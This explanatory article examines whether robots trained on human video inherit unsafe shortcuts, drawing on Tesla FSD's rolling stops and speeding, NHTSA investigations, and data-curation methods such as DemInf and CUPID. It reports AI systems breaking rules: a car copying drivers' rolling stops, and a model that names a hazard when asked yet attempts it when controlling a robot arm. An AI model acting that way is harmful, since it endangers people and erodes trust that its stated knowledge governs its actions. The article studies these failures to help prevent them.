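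This affects which bad habits a robot is likely to pick up. Skipping the switch depends on where the hand goes and in what order, which human video teaches best. Rough handling depends more on the fingers and force. Kareer and colleagues didn't try to estimate when a human hand was gripping, and left their robot to learn that from robot data. Shi and colleagues represented each hand only as open or closed. Both systems are therefore less likely to copy a careless grip than a careless route.

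Careful habits can transfer too. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the left arm must hold a spray head over a flower pot before the right arm opens the valve. After training on 30 minutes of human video and no robot demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 95% of 40 trials, and success required following the demonstrated order. Nobody tested what the robot would have done if the demonstrators had opened the valve too early in 30% of the clips.

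### When more footage helps

Punamiya and colleagues ran the same experiments in several laboratories on three different robots. Their main recipe combined robot demonstrations with eight hours of varied human video and two hours of human video showing the same objects and scene as the robot's setup. It improved performance by up to 30%, apart from the grocery-bagging failure.

Neither eight hours of varied human video nor two hours of matching video gave a significant gain alone. Combining them helped, and the benefit grew as the varied video increased from two hours to eight.

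A clip of someone far away reaching into a machine may have little effect on a particular robot. The risk is probably greater when a company films its own staff at the machine the robot will work on. That footage is the most likely to help the robot, but it is also full of local habits.

Punamiya and colleagues also found that people given identical instructions and tutorial videos still differed consistently in their timing, hand paths and hand coordination. A policy trained on one person could pick up that person's quirks. In their clothes-folding test, spreading a fixed two hours of footage over more people, up to 16, made the policy better at predicting a new person's movements in recordings, though they didn't measure this on a robot. If only one of the 16 has a bad habit, it appears in about 6% of the footage, but adding more people from the same site doesn't dilute a habit that everyone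 there shares.

### Human video against teleoperation

Wang and colleagues' results give developers a reason to use less robot data. With 30 minutes of human video per task, their robot succeeded in 92.5% of trials across four tasks, compared with 51.2% for a robot trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation per task.

Part of that gap comes from the policies, since the teleoperation baseline used an older design called ACT. When Wang and colleagues trained their own policy on each kind of data for the croissant task, it reached 95% with human video and 65% with teleoperation. Speed also helped, since a human demonstration took about 40 seconds and a teleoperated one about 60, so half an hour yields roughly 45 human demonstrations or 30 teleoperated ones. The researchers also found that the human demonstrations were smoother and more varied, with less idle time.

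The comparison measured success, not safety. But it is relevant to how habits could spread, because a system trained without robot demonstrations has no later stage in which a careful operator might correct what it learned from people. The demonstrators performed set tasks for researchers, whereas a company that used the same method on video of its staff would be relying on them to have worked safely.

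Teleoperation can pass on human failings as well. Robomimic, a set of benchmark tasks that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021, gave early evidence of this. For several simulated tasks, they collected 200 demonstrations from one skilled operator and 300 from six operators, two of whom were good, two adequate and two poor. Policies trained on the mixed set generally did worse on the harder tasks, despite having more demonstrations. Training did not filter out the weaker operators' influence, which is why developers often try to remove poor demonstrations beforehand. Like the newer studies, robomimic measured whether the robot finished the task, which a shortcut often helps it do.

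### Could later training suppress the habit?

No published study appears to have traced a specific unsafe habit from human video into a robot. Such a study would have to vary how often the people on video skip a precaution, then count how often the robot skips it. The experiments above show that conventions, routes and sequences can transfer. It is reasonable to infer that an unsafe habit would transfer in the same way, but there are two serious reasons to doubt it.

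One is that robots usually learn from robot data as well. Suppose half of the training examples for jams come from the 1,000 human clips and half from teleoperators who always use the switch. If the policy treats both as the same situation, it learns to skip with a probability of

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15

This halves the number of skips, but a robot that samples its actions would still have only a 4% chance of getting through a 20-jam day without skipping the switch. A robot that always takes the most common action does much better. If the teleoperators also recorded demonstrations on busy shifts, the probability of skipping on those shifts falls from 73% to about 37%, which is below half, so this robot would use the switch every time.

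The policy might also learn to tell human video from robot data, since one shows hands and the other shows grippers. It could then learn that the switch is sometimes skipped when hands are in view but never when a gripper is. Because the robot sees its own gripper, it would behave like the careful teleoperators.

Kareer and colleagues' results suggest that this protection may weaken as robots improve. With little earlier training, the policy's internal representations of human and robot recordings formed separate groups. With more varied training, they increasingly overlapped, and human skills transferred better. If the policy represents a hand at the machine and a gripper at the machine in nearly the same way, it has less basis for giving them different habits. Yuan and colleagues found that the representations of the two kinds of recording moved closer together in a VLA as they added human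 video, but they found no consistent change in a world-action model. The type of model may therefore affect how easily habits pass to the robot, though neither group tested this.

A separate safety check could also stop a bad action before the robot takes it. *SafeMimic* (2025) describes a robot that imitates a single video of a person and uses safety estimates it learned in simulation. These estimates predict whether an action is likely to lead to an unsafe outcome, so the robot doesn't have to trust the demonstration. However, the estimates can only cover dangers included in the simulation. A collision with a table is easy to include, but the simulation is less likely to include a machine that should have been switched off.

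The other reason for doubt is that many policies start from models that already contain a lot of information about danger. A VLA built on a good vision-language model may well have learned from its training data that people should switch off a machine before reaching into it. It is unclear whether this information affects what the robot does.

So far the evidence is discouraging. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model controlled a low-cost robot arm and received hazardous requests, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. When asked about the knife, the model could explain that children might cut themselves. When controlling the arm, it attempted the hazardous act in all 15 trials. It completed the harm in four and failed in the rest because the arm was clumsy. The model mentioned the harm in only three of its 464 logged calls to the robot.

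Adding a general safety reminder to a policy's prompt doesn't seem to help much either. In *SafeStage* (2026), a test of four robot policies, 71% of the runs that completed the task broke a safety requirement. With the reminder, 70% did.

Neither study covered habits learned from human video, and better models may link their general knowledge to their actions. For now, developers have little evidence that a robot's general knowledge will override a habit learned from its training footage.

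## What happened when cars learned from human drivers?

Tesla trains its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), on recordings from customers' cars. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, owners have driven more than 10.5 billion kilometers with it. That probably makes FSD the largest deployment of a machine trained on ordinary people's behavior.

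Driving data has better labels than web video. A car can record how far the driver turned the wheel and pressed the pedals, so nobody has to estimate the actions from pixels. The learning car also has the same body as the car people drove. But a log of steering and braking still doesn't label which actions were permissible.

### A rolling stop written in code

In October 2020, Tesla released an update that let some cars pass through all-way-stop intersections without stopping. Tesla programmed this feature; the software did not pick it up from human drivers, though many people drive this way.

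Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to turn the function on, the intersection had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be moving slower than 5.6 mph. There could be no relevant moving cars nearby, and no pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be good, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

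After two meetings in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled their rolling-stop function with a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions related to the function. Because the shortcut was an explicit function, Tesla could state exactly when it would happen and switch it off. A habit stored in a network's weights doesn't come with a list of the conditions that trigger it.

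### Signs that labelers ignored

In a second case, Tesla allegedly told some of the workers who label its video to disregard signs banning U-turns and right turns on red. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarizes the Business Insider investigation behind this claim, which drew on interviews with 17 current and former employees. One former worker thought the aim was to make the car "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules".

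If the account is accurate, human norms can also get into a machine through labeling, even if nobody programs a violation and no training clip contains one. When labelers skip a sign, the software has less information to distinguish that intersection from one without a sign. But the evidence is secondhand and concerns the instructions to workers. It doesn't establish that any car made an illegal turn as a result.

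### Learning from the drivers themselves

In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of FSD. Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had almost none of it (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Version 12 had no code for stopping at stop signs, because it had learned to drive from video of people driving.

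The Tesla slowed at one stop sign, rolled over the painted line and kept going. Tesla had disabled its programmed rolling stop a year and a half earlier, so this rolling stop probably came from the training data. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that in data Tesla had analyzed, only 0.5% of people actually stopped at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

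If Elluswamy's figure is right, behavior cloning on unselected driving would teach a policy to stop fully about one time in 200. Suppose a developer gives each full stop w times the weight of a rolling one. The policy then learns to stop with probability

0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

Reaching 50% takes a weight of 199, and reaching 99% takes about 19,700. More footage of ordinary driving would not help. Tesla's correction had to be deliberate, though Kothari doesn't describe how Tesla made it.

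Tesla trains on its customers' driving only where the person handled a situation well, according to Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer quoted in Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). Labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

A five-star rating is a label for ride quality. Passengers give five stars for a smooth, prompt ride, and a driver who creeps through an empty intersection can easily earn them. A strict test of legality would have thrown out nearly every clip with a stop sign in it.

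In *Article 39*, Tesla describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla lists good handling of traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning, meaning the network learns this from the examples without a programmed rule. Musk's remark about regulators suggests that at least one traffic rule did not emerge from the examples alone.

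On the same page, Tesla asks European regulators to let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. To support the request, Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen European samples in which the car was over the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it went no faster than the median vehicle around it. This shows that the car follows the descriptive norm for speed rather than the injunctive norm, the posted limit. Tesla reasonably argues that driving much slower than everyone else can be dangerous, but it is asking regulators to accept common practice in place of the rule.

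Former employees described a less orderly process to Reuters, which interviewed nine former labelers and a former self-driving engineer for a May 2026 investigation. The labelers marked examples of good and bad driving, though most of the clips they described showed FSD driving, not a person. Five of the employees said the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as a low priority. Reuters did not see the clips, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. If the accounts are right, Tesla corrected the habit that regulators had objected to but was slower to correct speeding, a similar habit.

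### The official record of violations

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. Its opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with no deaths. The incidents come from drivers' complaints, news reports and crash reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order. The main types were as follows, with some incidents counted under more than one:

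| Alleged violation | Crash-order reports | Complaints | News reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misjudging a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The total had risen to 80 reports by December 3, 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The letter also covered railroad crossings. According to an NHTSA extension memo (2026), Tesla asked for more time, partly because a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, many of them unrelated to violations. NHTSA's later *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until April 17, 2026, to finish its accounts of the individual incidents.

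The investigation was still at its first stage in September 2026 and had not led to a recall, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). A separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility has moved to an engineering analysis.

NHTSA is also weighing a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis but has not yet opened a defect investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), opened on October 9, covers about 1,000 vehicles and four alleged incidents, with no crashes. The petitioner supplied three videos. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates from the federal rules that the agency must grant or deny the petition by about January 21, 2027.

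These counts don't give a rate of violations, because many drivers never complain and some complaints may be mistaken. The violations also don't show that the cars crash more often than people do. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in its manually driven cars with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and a person was supervising FSD. Still, a system could plausibly crash less often than the drivers it learned from while disregarding stop signs as they do.

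### Did the car copy people?

A car that runs a red light may have copied people who did. It may also have misread the signal, followed a setting or obeyed its driver's foot. Different evidence would point to each:

| Explanation | What the car's logs would show | What a further test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Red light detected, but the car plans to go | More violations where people commit them, and fewer after retraining without those clips |
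| Misreading | Light missed, or recorded as green | Mistakes in both directions, including stops at green |
| A setting | Light or limit read correctly, with the option on | No violation with the option off |
| The driver | Pedal or steering input overriding the system | No violation when a simulation leaves out the input |

Some complaints are consistent with cars misreading traffic lights. Reuters (2025) reported on a Houston driver whose car ran red lights but also stopped at green ones. People seldom stop at green lights, so copying human drivers is a poor explanation for both errors together.

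A violation that people commit often is generally more likely to have been learned from them. Drivers speed and roll through stop signs all the time, but they rarely wait at a red light and then drive straight across, or turn into oncoming traffic. Imitation is therefore a more plausible cause of speeding and rolling stops than of the violations that dominate NHTSA's file.

In some of the crashes NHTSA lists, the car seems to have stopped completely before entering on red. According to the 新浪网 article, investigators concluded that the cars had detected the signal and made a bad decision. NHTSA's opening document does not include that conclusion, and other explanations are possible. The car could have responded to a green light meant for another lane, or to a spurious cue such as a neighboring car pulling away. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests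 a local problem, such as the position of the signals, more than a general habit.

Similar violations occurred before version 12. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles for faults that, according to Fortune (2023), included driving straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane. Version 11 and earlier versions relied much more on hand-written code.

It can be just as hard to tell whether a car learned to speed from people. In July 2026, a Belgian road-safety group, Johanna.be, drove about 400 kilometers with FSD. The car broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD在欧洲引发质疑* (2026). That looks like how many people drive, but the screen often showed a limit of 50 km/h even when it also showed that the car had recognized the 30 sign. If the software was using 50 as the limit, the average speed was within it. In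 other cases the cause may be a setting. One former labeler told Reuters that cars regularly went 20 to 30 mph over the limit after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max".

Driver input can also mislead people. Federal investigators found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

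In its December letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the evidence in the table's middle column. For each crash, Tesla must give a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must cover what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, what the car planned to do and what the driver did. With a network trained end to end, even this may not establish the cause of the violation, because the light shown on the screen isn't necessarily what determined the steering and braking. None of the questions mentions training data, so the answers may be able to rule out copying in some cases but not confirm it in others. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out that the public versions of federal crash records are redacted, so outsiders have less evidence.

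The stop sign in the 2023 demonstration is therefore still the best evidence of a copied shortcut. The system's developers linked its behavior to their own figures on human drivers, and they had to train it specially to behave differently.

### Why imitation alone fell short

Well before version 12, researchers had found that imitation was not enough for driving, but mostly for another reason. A policy that makes a small mistake ends up somewhere its demonstrators never were, such as too close to the curb. It has no examples of how to get back, so it makes further mistakes.

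Suppose a policy makes 10 decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If it recovers at once from every error, it will make about one bad decision in 100 seconds of driving. If its first error throws off everything that follows, the expected number is about 368:

1,000 − Σₜ 0.999ᵗ ≈ 368

The sum runs from t = 1 to 1,000 and gives the expected number of good decisions before the first error.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that plain behavior cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They added artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path, and penalized the model for collisions and for leaving the road.

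In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions in simulation and learns from a reward. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and sorted their test scenarios by collision risk. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the data covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenarios, the combination reduced failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone.

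The reward covered collisions and staying on the road. A policy that rolled through an empty intersection would have lost no reward, so this kind of training can make a car much safer while leaving a harmless-looking shortcut in place. Removing the shortcut requires a reward or constraint based on the traffic rule itself.

Later work has relied even less on human examples. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy without any human driving data. Copies of the policy drove among one another for 1.6 billion kilometers in simulated traffic, and the trained policy beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. Such a policy can't copy shortcuts from recordings of human drivers, but it can find its own if the reward permits them.

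Better training methods haven't ended traffic violations by self-driving cars. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in late 2025 over cars that failed to slow or stop fully for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The cause could again be something other than imitation.

### From roads to kitchens and factories

Tesla's cars learned shortcuts at stop signs from human drivers, even though cars have close to perfect action labels. This suggests that better labels won't keep shortcuts out of household and factory robots. Grading the clips for quality didn't solve the problem either.

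Human habits may transfer less strongly to robots than to cars. A car can repeat a driver's pedal movements exactly, but a robot has to adapt the path of a human hand to a different body, and later training on robot data may override what it learned.

Shortcuts will probably be harder to correct in robots than in cars, however. Traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, maps and cameras can locate the signs, and the car's speed shows whether it stopped, so a developer can check millions of recordings automatically. A factory may have an equally clear written rule about switching off a machine, but a head-mounted camera often can't show whether the power is on. Most household precautions aren't written down.

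Robots also lack a fleet of comparable size. Owners drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, so a fault that occurs once in a million miles would have appeared about 2,000 times that year, usually with a driver there to notice. A single robot clearing 20 jams a day would take about 137 years to clear a million, and if it skipped the switch one night without hurting anyone, there might be nobody there to notice.

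## Can bad demonstrations be filtered out?

Curation, which means choosing, weighting or removing training examples, can greatly improve how often a robot completes its task. It is less promising as a way to stop robots from copying unsafe shortcuts. Most filters for human video check whether a clip is usable, and more elaborate methods check whether a demonstration helps a robot succeed. A shortcut can pass either check, as rolling stops probably did when Tesla selected clips of good driving. A filter could look for unsafe acts directly, but it would have to catch almost all of them.

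### Filters for usable footage

Developers have good reason to filter human video, because training on raw clips can make a robot perform worse. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University and elsewhere trained a vision-language-action model on robot data and Ego4D, a collection of everyday first-person video. When the clips were unfiltered, the model did worse on a simulated benchmark than one trained on robot data alone.

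The researchers then cut the video into five-second clips and applied two filters. The first tracks points from frame to frame and keeps a clip only if at least 85% of the checks show limited, trackable motion. The second uses a hand detector and keeps a clip only if a hand fills between 2% and 50% of the picture in at least a tenth of the sampled frames. The motion filter cut the video from 3,976 hours to 1,893, and the hand filter cut it to 975. With the remaining clips, the policy overtook the one trained on robot data alone. Finer quality filters brought no further benefit, so the team left them out.

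*EgoForesight* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used similar filters on the human video for its first stage of training. The first filters removed clips that were too short, were badly blurred, or had too many black or frozen frames. The next removed clips with too few visible hands or too much camera movement. The software also checked hand paths. If a wrist jumped 75 centimeters between frames, for example, the software treated the tracking as invalid and held the robot hand's previous pose.

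In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues gave all human action labels a reliability of 0.2, compared with 1 for robot data. This reduces the influence of every human clip equally, so 30% of the jam-clearing clips would still show someone skipping the switch. It would help if careful teleoperators supplied as many examples as the human video. An equal mix gave a 15% probability of skipping in the earlier calculation, and weighting the human half at 0.2 lowers that to

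(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 + 1) = 0.05

*IronMind* (2026), a model from the robotics unit of the carmaker XPENG, uses more than 10,000 hours of human and robot data. Its developers reject frames with invalid camera data or implausible hand poses, then decide how often to train on each remaining frame f with a score:

p(f) = e(f) · g(f) · s_cam(f) · s_move(f) · b(f)

Here e and g are each 0 or 1, depending on whether a hand is visible and whether the camera tracking is stable, respectively. The next two terms favor a steady camera and a moving hand, and b rewards pauses at the boundary between two tasks. Like a filter that cuts idle time, this score probably disfavors footage of a worker waiting for a blade to stop, unless the wait falls at such a boundary.

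The developers also rescale human motion to match the pace of teleoperated robots, usually by slowing it down. This could turn a quick reach past a moving part into a slow one.

None of these properties separates safe acts from unsafe ones.

### Scoring demonstrations by consistency

Researchers who work with robot demonstrations have gone further and tried to score how good each one is. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced a method called DemInf. It looks for demonstrations whose actions are varied overall but predictable in any given situation. Mutual information expresses this in one number:

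I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

S is the situation, A is the action, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(A) is high when the dataset contains many different actions. H(A | S) is low when knowing the situation makes the action easy to guess.

DemInf first trains small networks to compress each situation and each action into a short list of numbers. Then, for every recorded moment, it finds the distance to the k-th most similar moment, comparing situation and action together. It counts how many moments have a situation within that distance (n_s) and how many have an action within it (n_a). Leaving out constants, the moment's score is

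−ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1)

where ψ, the digamma function, grows roughly like a logarithm. Low counts give a high score, because they mean that this kind of situation and this kind of action seldom occur except together. Finally, DemInf averages the scores over each demonstration and removes the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

On a simulated task of moving a can between bins, policies trained on data filtered by DemInf did over 10% better than policies trained on all the data. The filtering also helped on most of the real-robot tasks. All the data came from robots, mainly under human control.

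The jam-clearing example shows how such a score could go wrong. Earlier, 220 of the 300 workers on busy shifts skipped the switch, compared with 80 of the 700 on quiet shifts. If using or skipping the switch were the only thing that varied, each clip's contribution to the mutual information would be

log [P(action | shift) / P(action)]

| Shift | Action | Clips | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Skips the switch | 220 | 0.89 |
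| Quiet | Uses the switch | 620 | 0.24 |
| Busy | Uses the switch | 80 | −0.97 |
| Quiet | Skips the switch | 80 | −0.97 |

Removing the 160 lowest-scoring clips would eliminate every example of a shortcut on quiet shifts, but also every example of careful work on busy ones. A robot trained on the remaining clips would skip the switch whenever the line was busy.

Real demonstrations vary in many other ways, and some of these differences would help a filter identify careless work. In two of their tests, Hejna and colleagues had operators make deliberate mistakes, such as dropping objects or moving jerkily, and DemInf was good at finding these demonstrations. It might therefore remove some careless handling, but it is less likely to remove demonstrations in which people smoothly skip a precaution that most others skip too.

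Some scores may also penalize precautions that take extra time, such as walking to a switch before clearing a jam. Hejna and colleagues compared DemInf with VIP, a method that scores video by its apparent progress toward a goal. VIP doesn't need action labels, so it could run on human footage. It did well on the tests with deliberate mistakes, which the researchers attribute to the poor demonstrations being much longer than the good ones.

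Sojib and Begum, in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, look for mistakes that no one has labeled. Such a detector has to learn what correct behavior is from the demonstrations themselves. If most people take the same shortcut, it could flag the careful minority as incorrect.

### Scoring demonstrations by results

A different approach uses the robot's own attempts at the task to find out which demonstrations helped. Demo-SCORE, a method from 2025, trains a policy on all the demonstrations and records its successes and failures at several points in training. A classifier learns to tell situations in successful trials from situations in failed ones. Demo-SCORE then keeps the demonstrations whose situations look, on average, like those in successful trials.

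Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimate how much each demonstration contributed to what the robot did. They train a policy, run it m times, and give each trial i a return Rᵢ of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The score of a demonstration ξ is roughly

score(ξ) = (1/m) Σᵢ Rᵢ · influence(ξ, trial i)

The influence term estimates how much including ξ in the training set raised the likelihood of the robot's actions in that trial. CUPID approximates this with influence functions, because retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would take far too long. Influence functions use the gradients of the training loss to estimate how giving one example slightly more weight would change the policy. A demonstration gets a high score if it made successful actions more likely and a low score if it made failures more likely. CUPID drops the lowest-scoring demonstrations.

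Agia and colleagues tested filtering on a robot arm, with 25 trials per task. One task was to pull a book from a shelf, either sideways or upright depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, sideways pulls usually happened in front of a white background. The policy learned to rely on this spurious cue and succeeded only 44% of the time. After CUPID removed demonstrations that had contributed to the mistake, success rose to 84%. Demo-SCORE seemed to attribute failures to the stacked book, which was present in many of them but hadn't caused them.

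Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use influence in a way that doesn't require robot trials. Someone picks a small validation set of good demonstrations. For each moment (s, a) in the training data, the method finds the validation moment (s′, a′) that would push the policy's weights in the most similar direction:

score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

Here g is the direction of the push, scaled to length 1. The method averages these scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages. A banana-grasping test used 60 successful demonstrations and 40 failed ones. After the method filtered these using 10 good examples, the robot succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best rival method.

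Like Hejna and colleagues, these groups tested their methods only on robot data. Lee and colleagues leave for future work the case where training and validation data come from different bodies. Pseudo-actions would let developers compute the same scores for human video, but a clip of someone working carefully might look like a bad demonstration if the hand tracking is poor.

### Does success favor the shortcut?

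Shortcuts often work, so a method that rewards success is unlikely to remove them and may even favor them. Suppose a robot clears 95% of jams when it reaches straight in, but only 80% when it switches the machine off first, because it sometimes fumbles the switch. With a return of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average return is 0.9 for the shortcut and 0.6 for the careful approach. Curation based on those returns would favor clips of workers who left the machine running.

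No published experiment seems to have tested this with an unsafe shortcut, but one of Agia and colleagues' tasks comes close. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin into place by sliding it or by lifting and repositioning it. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding, and the policy learned only to slide. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, a change a camera couldn't detect, and the robot failed every time.

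DemInf rated the pick-and-place demonstrations lower because they varied more, and the robot kept sliding the bin. A version of CUPID that gave half its weight to a consistency score failed in the same way. This supports the worry that such scores favor a uniform, simple method over a safer but more varied one, although sliding a bin isn't careless in itself.

The same experiment shows how success-based scoring can help. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of them, and the robot then succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. This worked because the trials had exposed the weakness of sliding. If Agia and colleagues had tested only with the original bin, sliding might have looked fine.

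This suggests that developers can answer the objection by including safety in the definition of success. In the packaging-machine example, a trial would count as a success only if the robot cleared the jam with the power off. A sensor on the test machine could record whether it was off. CUPID could then trace each skipped shutdown back to the clips that made it more likely, without anyone having to label all 1,000.

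This is probably the most promising use of these methods, but it has two limits. Developers have to think of each precaution in advance and find a way to measure it, and the shortcut has to occur during the trials. If a robot skips the switch in 1% of jams, there is only a 22% chance that it will do so at least once in 25 trials (1 − 0.99²⁵).

A validation set chosen by safety specialists, though seemingly simpler, can easily miss a skipped precaution because the precaution is a missing action. A worker who reaches into a running machine makes much the same movements as one who has already switched it off, so nearly every moment of the unsafe clip has a good match in the careful examples. Lee and colleagues had a related problem in simulation, where successful and failed demonstrations began with the same reach, so they left the reach out of their validation set. A similar fix for the packaging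 machine would be to validate only on the moments when a worker should be heading for the switch.

Agia and colleagues found that π0, a large pretrained VLA, performed better after post-training on data that CUPID had selected for smaller policies. This suggests that the model's general knowledge had not prevented poor demonstrations from hurting its performance.

### Asking a model to spot unsafe clips

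Developers could also use a vision-language model to look for unsafe acts directly. *Ego Guidance* and *IronMind* already use one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to write a short description of what the person is doing in every clip. Adding a question about safety would be easy, but it is less clear whether the answer would be reliable.

*iSafetyBench* (Abdullah, Rawat and Vyas, 2025) tested eight models on 1,100 industrial clips from YouTube, each four to eight seconds long. Of these, 420 showed hazards, such as unsafe forklift use, clothing caught in a machine or a collapsing shelf. In the main test, models had to pick the one correct description from 16 options. Accuracy ranged from 21.5% to 40.3% on the hazard clips and from 25.0% to 48.8% on routine clips, compared with about 6% for guessing.

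These scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Seven of the eight models tested were small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the other was GPT-4o, and models have improved a lot since then. The test also asked which hazard a clip showed, while a filter only has to decide whether the clip is unsafe. A model that confuses two kinds of forklift accident would answer the question wrong but could still correctly flag the clip as unsafe. The benchmark doesn't measure how many unsafe clips a filter would catch or how many safe ones it would wrongly drop.

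Some obstacles will remain however good the models get. A fire or a collapsing shelf is easy to see, but a missing precaution can look exactly like routine work. *Ego Guidance* cuts its video into five-second clips, and the developers of *IronMind* split theirs into segments that each have a single purpose. If a worker switches off the machine in one segment and pulls out the carton in the next, the second segment alone doesn't show whether she did it safely. Developers should therefore run a safety model on the whole recording before cutting it. The model would also need information about the local rules.

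### How good would the filter have to be?

Assume that a model catches 80% of the 300 clips in which a worker leaves the machine running, and wrongly drops 10% of the 700 careful ones. That leaves 60 bad clips and 630 good ones, so bad clips make up 60/690, or 8.7%, of the new training set. This is a large improvement on 30%. But a robot that samples its actions at that rate, with 20 jams a day, would still skip the switch at least once on most days:

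1 − (1 − 0.087)²⁰ ≈ 0.84

Better filters help, but more slowly than one might expect. The table keeps the share of good clips wrongly dropped at 10%, except in the first row, where there is no filter:

| Bad clips caught | Bad clips left | Share of training set | Days with at least one skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 60 | 8.7% | 84% |
| 95% | 15 | 2.3% | 38% |
| 99% | 3 | 0.5% | 9% |

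If the policy matched the frequencies exactly, even one remaining bad clip would lead to a skip about once a month. A real network wouldn't be that precise and might ignore a single odd clip or copy it too often.

Having people check the clips the model flagged would not solve this. With the 80% filter, they would review 310 clips and restore the 70 careful ones, but they would never see the 60 bad clips the model missed.

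The filter helps much more if the robot always takes the most common action. On busy shifts, it would reduce the skips from 220 to 44 and the careful clips from 80 to 72. Careful clips would then outnumber skips, so this robot would use the switch every time.

That result depends on the filter working equally well on busy shifts. If piled-up cartons hid the switch and the filter caught only half of the busy-shift skips, 110 clips of skipping would remain against 72 careful ones, and the robot would go back to skipping. Developers should therefore measure a filter's misses separately for each situation in which people behave differently, rather than rely on one overall figure.

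### What removal costs

Removing demonstrations can make a robot perform worse. Agia and colleagues found that dropping almost any demonstration hurt the policy on a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, even though some of the demonstrations came from poor operators. In contrast, about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube. Hejna and colleagues found that a real robot putting a pen in a cup did slightly better when trained on all the demonstrations than on the best half.

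A filter aimed at rare unsafe acts would also discard a lot of good footage. If 1% of 10,000 clips were unsafe, a filter with the error rates above would remove 80 of the 100 unsafe clips, along with 990 safe ones. Dropping a tenth of the good clips in Egocentric-100K would discard about 10,000 hours of footage.

The clips a filter wrongly removes may also be unusually valuable. When something slips and the person catches it, the clip can look like a mistake, but it shows how to recover. Ge and colleagues' robot, which had learned only from successful demonstrations, never recovered from a failure.

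A filter that removed everything a model recognized as hazardous would delete the few clips in which people respond well to an emergency. The hazard labels in Abdullah and colleagues' benchmark, for example, include people escaping from danger and helping injured workers.

Developers can sometimes keep most of a clip that shows a shortcut. During training, *IronMind* ignores errors in predicted actions at the boundaries between tasks. Developers could do the same for the few seconds when a worker reaches into the running machine, so the policy would still learn from the rest of the recording. This might not be enough for a model that also learns to predict video frames, because it could pick up the shortcut from the images.

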